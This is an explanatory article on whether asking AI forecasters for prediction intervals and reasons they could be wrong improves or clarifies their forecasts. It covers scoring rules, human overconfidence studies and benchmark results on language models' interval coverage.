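# Asking AI systems for confidence intervals and for reasons they could be wrong, as a check on their forecasts

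## What the model is asked for and how its answers are scored

Judgmental forecasting means putting numbers on future events that no ready-made statistical model covers, such as whether a government will fall or how many cars a company will deliver next quarter. Large language models now do a good deal of this work, usually as agents that search the news, collect past data and return a probability or an estimate within minutes. As a precaution, people who use these forecasts often also ask the model for a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%, and for an explanation of how its forecast could turn out wrong. Testing whether these requests help is difficult because "help" can mean making the forecast more accurate or making the reader better informed.

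### One question, three answers

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, put 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles to language models. One of them concerned the silver market: by how many million ounces would demand exceed supply in 2025? Here are three answers a model might give (the answers are invented, the question is real):

- A point estimate: 120 million ounces.
- A prediction interval: 120 million ounces, with a 90% chance that the figure falls between 100 and 140.
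- An interval with a failure account: the same numbers, followed by an explanation. "The deficit would be smaller if high prices drew more scrap silver onto the market, or if makers of solar panels found ways to use less metal. The estimate also leans on one trade body's accounts, and other bodies count investors' purchases differently."

The answer turned out to be 117.6.

Prompts usually call the range in the second answer a confidence interval. Statisticians reserve that name for a range around an unknown fixed quantity, such as a long-run average, and call a range for a single future observation a prediction interval. After a thousand rolls of a die, the confidence interval for the average is very narrow and lies around 3.5, but a prediction interval for the next roll still runs from about 1 to 6. If the user wants a range for the next value and the model gives one for the average, the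 range will be far too narrow. The 90% interval here is also a central one, which means the model puts a 5% chance on an outcome below 100 and a 5% chance on an outcome above 140. The two ends are therefore the 5% and 95% quantiles of its forecast.

The forecast on a yes/no question is already a probability. Users sometimes ask for a range around it ("60%, give or take 10"), but they can't check that range the way they would check an interval for silver. The event either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome falls inside or outside the range. Users can instead check the stated probability itself over many questions.

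The third answer is the failure account. The prompt can ask the model why its forecast might be wrong, or it can ask for a premortem, a technique borrowed from human planning teams. In a premortem, the model imagines that the forecast has already failed and explains why. The failure account can also consist of cruxes, which are sub-questions whose answers would change the forecast.

The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that decision makers struggle to use the bare probability of one outcome. It says they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. The failure account, in which the model explains how its forecast could be wrong, is meant to provide much of this information.

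The need grows when the outcome is years away. People usually learn to trust a forecaster by watching the forecasts come true or fail, but users now ask these systems about outcomes that will not be known for a very long time. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a session with Autocast, a tool from the forecasting platform Metaculus that accepts almost any question, in which one question was whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Anyone who acts on that answer must do so before the outcome is known, and can judge its reliability only by what comes with the answer and by the tool's record on other questions.

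Long reasoning creates a similar difficulty even on short-range questions. According to Telling the Future, a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. Retracing all of this work would take a reader the week that the tool was supposed to save. An interval summarizes the uncertainty in that work in two numbers, and a failure account gives the reader a short list of places to check first.

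The same model produces the forecast, the confidence interval and the list of reasons the forecast could be wrong. If it overlooked something when forecasting, it may overlook it again when it writes the list. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, remarks that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly. A list of plausible risks is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the important ones.

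### Two effects to keep apart

Suppose that asking a model why it could be wrong leads it to change its silver estimate from 120 to 118, which is slightly closer to the actual figure. Now suppose instead that the estimate stays at 120 but the interval widens from 100–140 to 80–160. The estimate is no more accurate than before, but if this model's wide intervals do go with larger errors, the reader knows more about how far to trust it.

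Asking a model for confidence intervals and reasons it could be wrong may improve its forecasts, and it may also help readers judge how reliable those forecasts are. These effects need separate tests. To test the first, a researcher runs the same questions with and without the request and compares the errors. To test the second, the researcher compares the model's stated reliability with its performance, checking whether 90% intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time, whether intervals are wider where errors are larger, and whether forecasts fail for the reasons listed in its output.

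If a model is overconfident, any request that makes it express more doubt will improve its scores, even if the reasons it lists for doubt are generic. A better score therefore doesn't show that the reasons were useful. The worked examples below show the arithmetic.

### How good AI forecasters are at the end of 2026

Both requests would be of little interest if the forecasts were poor, as they were until fairly recently. The usual human comparison is with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probability and outcome, so lower is better. The best model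 in the paper's sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The superforecasters scored 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses.

By July 2026 superforecasters had mostly lost their lead over AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and several AI systems. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into sub-questions, retrieves recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Testing whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value means that the data do not rule out equal accuracy, but it does not prove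 it. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On the market half, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

In October Harford reported the benchmark's accuracy index at 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The best humans and the best AI systems are nearly level, and both are far from 100, the score for perfect foresight. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 50, and one who gives 68.9% to each of a series of events that all happen gets 68.9.

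On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. One man in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, spending a couple of thousand dollars. The Cup is a small sample, with about fifty questions a season according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, made a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus's own tournament. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

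Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, objects to the word "parity". Its paper *Not So Fast* points out that the human baseline on ForecastBench dates from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated, though they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also raises the possibility of copying, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it could see. The first objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. But Wilson's professionals were answering live questions in 2026, and the gap there was just as small. Near parity with skilled humans is the right summary for the sort of question these contests use.

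The Cup runs over four months, so it does not test forecasts over years. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists other kinds of question on which AI forecasters are not yet proven: conditional questions (if this party wins, what happens to the stock market?), causal questions, and questions about the progress of AI itself. Both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. As of mid-2026, ForecastBench contained only yes/no questions, with questions about quantiles planned for the autumn. Accuracy on yes/no questions does not guarantee good intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models and found that every model's 90% intervals were too narrow.

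### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, uses the standard example from weather forecasting, in which it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 70% cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

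A forecaster can also easily be well calibrated without knowing anything about the case at hand. Suppose 60 of 200 yes/no questions resolve yes. Forecaster A looks up how often such questions resolve yes, finds 30%, and answers 30% to all 200. A is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 30% of the events happened, but A's answers don't help anyone tell which of the 200 events to prepare for.

Forecaster B answers 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 happen. B is also perfectly calibrated, but only B shows discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to what turns out true than to what turns out false.

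Discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that will not, usually fades as the horizon lengthens. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which the Hindustan Times describes, found that superforecasters discriminated as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. At a long enough range, every forecaster is in A's position and can do no better than the base rate. A model that answers close to the base rate on a question about 2040 may therefore be right to do so, but its answer is not evidence that it knows anything about the particular case.

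One common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Forecaster A gets 0.5 and forecaster B gets 0.86.

### Scoring stated probabilities

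The Brier score takes in both properties at once. For N forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − o)²

Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything guarantees a score of 0.25. In the example above, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.09.

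The score is proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they think. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q, so the expected score is lowest, and so best, at that point. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the growth of such rules into a general method to the 1970s, when researchers applied them in meteorology, economics and psychology.

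When one groups forecasts by their stated value, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen; with a base rate of 30%, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and it is zero for both A and B. Resolution is the average squared distance of each group's observed frequency from the base rate. It is zero for A and 0.12 for B (a quarter of 0.6² plus three quarters of 0.2²). Subtracting 0.12 from the uncertainty of 0.21 gives B's score of 0.09.

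The split shows how a request can improve the score without adding any insight. A model that answers 90% to every question in a batch of which 70% resolve yes has a Brier score of 0.25. If asking for reasons it could be wrong lowers every answer to 80%, the score improves to 0.22. The model is less overconfident, but it still cannot tell which questions are more likely to resolve yes. If a second model answers 70% to every question in the same batch, matching the share that resolve yes, and the same request lowers its answers to 60%, its score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22. An experiment on the first model would find that the request helps, and an experiment on the second would find that it hurts, even though the only effect in both cases was to lower every answer by ten points.

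Research on language models often reports the expected calibration error in place of the Brier score, or next to it. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, usually ten groups ten points wide, and computes:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average stated confidence in the group|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 40 of them its average stated confidence is 90%, and it gets 30 right, or 75%. On the other 60 its average confidence is 60%, and it gets 36 right, or 60%. The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.06. Across all the answers, average confidence is 72% and accuracy is 66%, so the six-point error here is all overconfidence. The measure ignores whether confidence is too high or too low, so a model that is too cautious by six points would also get 0.06.

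A low expected calibration error is a good sign only when accompanied by some measure of discrimination. Forecaster A gets a perfect score of zero, and so does any model that has learned its average accuracy on a type of question and repeats that figure every time. The score also depends on how the researcher draws the group boundaries, and errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out.

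### Scoring intervals

For numerical questions, the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome. Intervals with a stated level of 90% should have coverage close to 90%, and lower coverage means overconfidence. Coverage alone is even easier to game than calibration. Qin and Andriushchenko note that a model that always answers "from minus infinity to plus infinity" has 100% coverage. To get 90%, it could give an infinite range nine times in ten and an extremely narrow one the tenth time. Researchers therefore also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. Lindgren says forecasts should aim for the least uncertainty that calibration allows, which for intervals means the narrowest ranges that still have their stated coverage.

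The interval score, which some papers call the Winkler score, combines the two. For an interval from l to u with stated level 1 − α, and an outcome y:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u

If the outcome falls inside the interval, the score is the interval's width. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) describe the width as the forecast's sharpness and add a penalty for a miss that grows in proportion to the distance and is steeper for higher stated confidence levels. At 90%, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better, although some older literature flips the sign.

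In the silver example, a wider interval of 80 to 160 would also have contained the actual deficit of 117.6, but it would have scored 80, which is worse than the 40 for the interval of 100 to 140. If the deficit had been 150, the narrower interval would have missed by 10 and scored 40 + 20 × 10 = 240, while the wider one would still have scored 80. The penalty for that one miss is 200, five times the narrower interval's width, so whether it is better to give narrow intervals routinely depends on how often they miss.

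With a penalty factor of 20, a forecaster gets the lowest expected interval score for a 90% interval by reporting the true 5% and 95% quantiles. Suppose the forecaster raises the upper end u by one small unit. The width always grows by one unit, but the penalty falls by 20 units if the outcome lies above u. Raising u therefore improves the expected score only while the probability of an outcome above u is greater than 1 in 20, or 5%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so intervals that are too narrow or too wide have worse expected scores. For an 80% interval, the factor is 10 and the best interval leaves a 10% probability in each tail.

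Getting the width wrong worsens the score less than one might expect. The table assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the forecaster centres the interval correctly and labels it 90%.

| Actual coverage of the "90%" interval | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.30 | 4.78 |
| 90% | 3.29 | 4.13 |
| 99% | 5.15 | 5.21 |

An interval that misses a quarter of the time, when it should miss a tenth, scores only 16% worse than the ideal interval and better than the one that almost never misses. Those two failings matter very differently to a reader who plans around a 90% range, so studies need to report coverage separately from the interval score.

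A forecaster who gives the same interval every time can reach the right coverage overall, much as one who always gives the base rate can be calibrated. Such an interval sums up past experience but tells the reader nothing specific to the current forecast. Suppose a price barely moves in half of all months (standard deviation 1) and swings widely in the other half (standard deviation 3), and a forecaster can tell which sort of month is coming. Intervals that adapt to the month have 90% coverage in both sorts, an average width of 6.6 and an expected score of 8.3. A fixed interval can also reach 90% coverage overall, but its width is 7.7 and its expected score is worse, at 10.5. It covers nearly 100% of outcomes in the quiet months but only 80% in the turbulent ones, when the reader most needs the range.

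The plain interval score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so questions with large numbers dominate an average over mixed questions. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the interval's ends and of the outcome before scoring, which makes the score depend on ratios. If the outcome is 150, the interval 100 to 140 scores 0.34 for its width and 1.38 for the miss, or 1.72 in total, while the interval 80 to 160 scores 0.69. Multiplying the outcome and both intervals by a thousand would not change these scores. The method works only for positive quantities.

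If a model gives several intervals for one question along with its median estimate, the weighted interval score averages them all. Bracher and colleagues describe its use in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of epidemic forecasts that required a median and 11 intervals from each team:

weighted interval score = [½ × |y − median| + sum of (α/2) × (interval score at that level)] / (number of intervals + ½)

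With no intervals, the weighted score is the distance between the median and the outcome. Comparing this distance with the full score helps separate a request's effect on the central forecast from its effect on the intervals. In the silver example with an outcome of 150, a median of 120 is off by 30 whichever interval comes with it. The weighted score is 18 with an interval of 100 to 140 and 12.7 with an interval of 80 to 160, a difference due entirely to the interval. If a request lowers the weighted score but leaves the median's error unchanged, it has improved the information about uncertainty but not the central forecast.

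The score's components can also show what went wrong with a forecast. Bracher and colleagues compare two statistical models of influenza over the 2016/2017 season. Their intervals were about equally wide, but one model received larger penalties for outcomes that fell outside its intervals. Both models were too cautious, with 80% intervals that covered 88% and 100% of outcomes, so forecasting systems are not always overconfident.

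These formulas can't score the reasons a model gives for why its forecast could be wrong. A researcher can score the accompanying forecast, or wait for the outcome and judge whether the model named what went wrong. A person or another model has to make that judgment, and a vague reason, such as "unexpected events could change the picture," will seem to match almost any outcome.

### How many resolved questions a check needs

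Coverage is a proportion, so its sampling error follows from a standard formula. With true coverage c and n independent questions:

standard error of coverage = √(c × (1 − c) / n)

For 90% intervals (c = 0.9) and 100 questions (n = 100), the standard error is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, or 3 points, so a perfectly calibrated model will often show coverage anywhere from 84% to 96%. The standard error is 6 points with 25 questions and 1.5 with 400. A hundred questions are enough to detect that a model's true coverage is 75%, but telling 90% from 87% takes 400 or more. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions the standard error is just under 1 point, so chance could not plausibly explain a ten-point shortfall.

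Individual users seldom have anything like that. A model whose 90% intervals actually contain the outcome only 75% of the time still has about a one-in-four chance of capturing at least nine outcomes out of ten, so a user who has tracked only ten forecasts may find such a record more reassuring than it should be.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and forecasting questions often are not. A single surprise, such as a war that moves oil, shipping and inflation together, can push the outcomes of a dozen questions outside their intervals. If 100 questions come in 20 clusters of five, and hits and misses within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 3 points to about 5, which is what it would be with about 33 independent questions.

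Testing whether a request improves forecasts takes even more data, because the improvement is likely to be small compared with the luck in any one outcome. Putting the same questions to the model with and without the request, and analysing the difference question by question, helps a great deal. Lindgren recommends such paired differences for comparing any two forecasting methods, since a hard question is hard for both. Even so, if the Brier scores with and without the request typically differ by 0.1 on a single question, it would take about 400 questions for an average gain of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025 was 0.02.

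Researchers can't quickly measure coverage for forecasts that reach years ahead. To score a hundred questions about 2040, they have to wait until 2040. Until then, anyone who relies on a model's 90% interval for that year is assuming that the coverage measured on questions that resolve within months also holds for questions that resolve in decades.

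## How people respond to the same two requests

Decision analysts and psychologists tried both requests on people decades before anyone tried them on a language model. The ranges people gave were far too narrow, and people who had to argue against their own answers became less sure of them. These findings are the main reason to expect the same requests to be of any use with a model. Few of the experiments measured whether people's answers became more accurate, and those that did found small gains or none.

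### Ranges that are too narrow

In the standard experiment, from Harvard, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked people to estimate fractiles (quantiles) for unknown quantities, such as total US egg production in 1965. The range between the 25% and 75% fractiles should contain the true figure half the time, but only about 33% of these ranges did, according to *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991). *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa's paper, describes how they then gave some participants extensive feedback and pleaded with them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", after which the share rose to 43%.

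The gap between people's stated confidence and their accuracy is wider at higher confidence levels. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that when experiments ask people for 90% confidence intervals, the intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time.

How often people's ranges contain the answer also depends on the question. Block and Harper asked 100 psychology students for 50% ranges. The ranges contained the answer 49% of the time for things the students had seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, but only 29% of the time for things they had not seen, such as the area of Singapore. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and it also occurs in language models. A printed warning against overconfidence raised the 29% to 38%, but it did not improve the students' estimates, because the centre of the ranges was off by a factor of 6.5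 with or without the warning.

Soll and Klayman (2004) found that the shortfall comes mainly from people setting ranges that are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. On a bell curve, an 80% range cut to 40% of its proper width contains the truth 39% of the time. People also set widths erratically, too wide on one question and too narrow on the next, but this contributes less. Asking for the two ends of the range in separate questions helped modestly.

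People also pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for. On a bell curve, a 90% range should be about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range, but Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that the width hardly changed when they requested a different level. The participants were also less confident in their ranges than the requested level implied, and the ranges contained the true figure even less often than the participants expected. In an example from *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, people give a 90% range for the population of Spain and then say there is a 50% chance that it contains the true figure.

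People seem to judge a range better than they produce one. Winman, Hansson and Juslin, in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), found that overconfidence almost vanished when people stated the probability that a given range contained the answer. They explain the difference with a "naive sampling model", in which people treat the few cases they remember as if these showed the full spread. Suppose someone who has to guess a city's population remembers five similar cities. If the city is a random draw from the same group, the chance that its population falls between the smallest and largest of the five is only 4 in 6, or 67%, but the person will feel nearly certain that it does. If the question is instead whether the city has more than 200,000 people, the share of remembered cities above that number is a noisy guide, but it is right on average.

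### Spreading probability over every outcome

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, built a method on this difference. They divided the whole range of outcomes into bins (below 40°F, 40 to 49, 50 to 59 and so on), and people gave each bin a probability so that the total was 100%. The researchers then computed a 90% range by starting with the most probable bin and adding neighbouring bins until the total reached 90%.

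| What people estimated | Coverage of 90% ranges stated directly | Coverage of 90% ranges computed from bins |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The coverage levels for the two weather questions are weak evidence on their own, because everyone was forecasting nearly the same few days and the hits and misses were therefore far from independent. The comparison between the two formats is more reliable, because both were used to forecast much the same weather.

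The extra coverage came from wider ranges rather than better estimates. For the presidents, the computed ranges were twice as wide, at 36 years against 18. The midpoints of the computed ranges were not significantly closer to the truth in any of the three experiments. Haran and colleagues also found that people who had used the bins gave wider ranges afterwards when asked directly, 21 years against 16, which suggested that the exercise had changed how they thought.

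Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubted that assigning probabilities to bins makes people less overconfident. People given a form with ten bins may put a few percent in each, even those they consider impossible, and that alone widens the range computed from their answers. Hu and Simmons therefore asked everyone for a best guess, randomly assigned some people to fill in the bins, and measured everyone's confidence in the guess the same way.

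In one of the ten experiments, American football fans predicted a team's score and stated the probability that they were within five points. They said 60.5% on average and were right 37.7% of the time. Filling in the bins raised the stated probability by about 4 percentage points compared with doing nothing extra. In another experiment, 1,816 people guessed other people's preferences. Filling in the bins raised their stated probability by a similar amount, whether they did it before or after guessing, and their guesses were no more accurate. Some of the other experiments found no effect, and the attempt to replicate the carryover to later ranges failed.

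Most of the experiments that compared widths reproduced the wider ranges. The same exercise can therefore widen people's 90% range and strengthen their belief in their best guess. Hu and Simmons trust the stated probabilities more than the range widths, because the probabilities correlated with people's willingness to bet on their guesses (r = 0.28) and the widths did not. They are probably right that the bins don't make people more doubtful. But the bins can still help someone who only needs a range that contains the outcome more often, as long as the ranges would otherwise be too narrow.

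Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, offer a reason why people's distributions are too narrow even when they know their knowledge is poor. Someone forecasting the finishing time of a randomly chosen marathon runner has to allow for both the variation among runners and their own uncertainty about the average. People get the variation roughly right but don't add enough for their uncertainty about the average. Suppose, for illustration, that times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes and the forecaster's guess at the average is typically off by 30. The forecast should then have a standard deviation of √(40² + 30²) = 50 minutes, so a 90% range should extend 82 minutes either side of the guess. A forecaster who allows only for the variation among runners would extend the range 66 minutes either side, and it would contain the actual time only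 81% of the time.

### Arguing against one's own answer

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the classic test of asking people for reasons they might be wrong. People answered two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that they were right. On a second set of questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. When they wrote reasons, their average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so overconfidence shrank from 9 points to 3.

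The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Slightly less than half of that gain came from better calibration. The rest came from more correct answers and better resolution, but neither change was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues compare the improvement in calibration to what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff achieved by training people with feedback on their results. That training carried over modestly to several other tasks and not at all to two (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980, *Training for calibration*).

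In a follow-up with 200 people, participants chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only writing a reason against the answer significantly improved calibration, and accuracy barely changed (63.8% to 65.3%). Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway. The improvement from writing one of each was not statistically significant, and the opposing reason in that group often only qualified the supporting one.

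In the first experiment, people also rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Listing contrary reasons made people a little less confident overall, but it did not lower their confidence more when the contrary reason was strong, as better discrimination would require.

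*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments that measured bias, not confidence or forecasting accuracy. In the first, people with firm views on the death penalty evaluated research about it. Asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had produced the opposite result reduced their bias more than telling them to be fair. The result was the same in the second experiment, in which people tested a first impression of someone's personality.

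Listing contrary reasons can also change the estimate itself. When people see an arbitrary number, called an anchor, before estimating, their estimates move towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts' estimates moved less when they listed arguments against the anchor. This improves accuracy only when the anchor is misleading.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, gave participants in geopolitical forecasting tournaments less than an hour of training against common biases. Their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of an untrained group. The training covered several techniques at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of considering reasons a forecast could be wrong.

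### The premortem

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events that might happen and events they were told to treat as having already happened. Certainty about the outcome led people to give more reasons, and more concrete ones. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not check whether they were correct.

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem, which uses the same device for planning, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down possible causes alone, the team reads them out in turn, and the leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein cites the 1989 experiments as showing a 30% improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes. That overstates the result, because people who produce more reasons don't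 necessarily produce more correct ones.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem with 178 people who assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other kinds of critique did, including a list of pros and cons. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment measured only confidence, and the people who stayed confident may have been right.

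### A second guess that assumes the first is wrong

Herzog and Hertwig (2009) measured accuracy and found that people could improve it by criticizing their first estimate, making a second, and averaging the two. Participants estimated the dates of historical events. They were then asked to assume that their estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too high or too low, and estimate again. The average of the two estimates was about 4% closer to the truth than the first alone. People who simply guessed again gained almost nothing from averaging, while averaging with another person's guess gained about 7%.

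Averaging two guesses can help even if the second is worse than the first, as long as the second moves in the right direction or at least is wrong in a different way. If an event happened in 1800 and the first guess is 1780, the average is closer to the truth whenever the second guess falls between 1780 and 1860. A second guess of 1850 is much worse than the first, but the average, 1815, is better.

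### What to expect from a language model

If models behave like people, their 99% intervals will be hardly wider than their 90% intervals. Coverage should improve when the prompt supplies a range, or a set of bins, and asks for probabilities. Asking for reasons the forecast could be wrong should lower stated confidence by a few points, and should work better when the prompt doesn't also ask for reasons in favour. The central forecast should change little unless the user asks for a second estimate and averages the two.

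Models probably don't respond to these requests exactly as people do. People found it hard to argue against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues had to drop 11 of the 66 people in the contrary-reason group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. A model will write a fluent objection to almost any answer, so asking for one may work only as a hint that the user wants a lower number. Narrow ranges may also have a different cause in models than in people. A model with search and code can compute quantiles from hundreds of past values instead of relying on five remembered ones, though it still has to decide whether the past is a good guide to the case at hand.

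The premortem was designed for teams, where people hesitate to criticise a plan their boss likes. A single model has no colleagues, so premortem prompts need to be tested separately on models. Averaging two estimates could help a model more or less than it helps a person. A model can make its second estimate in a new rollout without seeing the first, which a person can't forget, but two rollouts of one model may share most of their errors. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging cuts the mean squared error by only 5%.

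*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) sets out a direct comparison, which is now under way. People and LLMs both give probabilities over a range of outcomes, and an answer counts as overprecise if its spread is smaller than that of the true distribution. Moore's earlier work with Soll suggests that this test is lenient. A model that reproduced the 40-minute spread of the marathon times exactly would pass even if its guess at the average were typically off by 30 minutes, and its 90% intervals would then miss almost one runner in five.

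## How often models' intervals contain the outcome

In most tests, language models' 90% prediction intervals contain the outcome less than 80% of the time. The models are overconfident, though less so than people in psychology experiments, whose 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. The shortfall varies a lot with the model and the kind of question, and it almost disappeared in a recent test on economics experiments.

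### A thousand questions from the news

The broadest test is QuantSightBench, the source of the silver question. Qin and Andriushchenko generated questions automatically from news articles and kept those with numerical answers that were supposed to be uncertain beforehand. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the documented training cutoffs of all 11 models. About a quarter are about business, finance and technology, and most of the others are about politics, transport, culture, crime and sport.

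The models answered in three settings:

- Question only.
- Question with a short description of the background.
- Question with a search tool. The model could query about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 as often as it liked, with up to five articles per search.

The prompt for the search setting asks for a lower end, a median and an upper end. It also tells the model to give wide intervals if it finds nothing relevant, so these results already reflect some prompting towards caution.

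With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage (79.1%), followed by Grok 4 (76.4%), GPT-5.4 (75.3%) and GPT-5.1 (74.6%). GLM-4.7 (62.7%) and DeepSeek v3.2 (61.5%) had the lowest. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall from 90%, but it could easily have changed the order of the top few models. If outcomes followed a bell curve around the models' estimates, 75% coverage would mean the intervals were 30% narrower than they should be, and DeepSeek's would be about half the right width.

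Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Searching the news helped the models with downloadable weights most, but it did not always help the others. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 76 to 78% of outcomes with the background description alone, slightly more than with search. Claude Sonnet 4.5's contained 70 to 73% with the description and 68% with search.

### How far the intervals miss

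Qin and Andriushchenko score the logarithms of the numbers, so missing by a factor of two carries the same penalty whether the answer is 10 or 10 million. At the 90% level, the penalty is about 14 points for missing by a factor of two, 46 for a factor of ten, and 138 for a factor of a thousand.

GPT-5.4's average score was 7.3. An interval would score that much from width alone only if its upper end were about 1,500 times its lower end, so most of the average must come from penalties on the quarter of questions that the model missed. If the widths contribute 1 point, which corresponds to an upper end 2.7 times the lower one, each miss adds about 26 points on average. That is the penalty for an outcome 3.6 times the upper end of the interval, or the lower end divided by 3.6.

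A small number of absurd answers could also produce such an average. If a model answers in thousands when the answer should be in millions, 50 such mistakes in 1,000 questions would add 6.9 points to the average. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a bot that lost 80 points on a single Metaculus question because of a units error.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, report a similar pattern on questions that resolve the next day. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol in five agent programs and computed a relative weighted interval score for its numerical forecasts. Four of the programs scored between 0.87 and 0.92, and the fifth scored 4.15. On multiple-choice questions the fifth program was only slightly worse than the rest, with a Brier score of 0.37 against 0.33 to 0.35. A few very large errors would explain the difference, because a numerical forecast can be wrong by any amount,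 while a probability can be off by at most 100 percentage points.

Widening every interval by 40% would correct many near misses, but it would not correct an answer in the wrong units.

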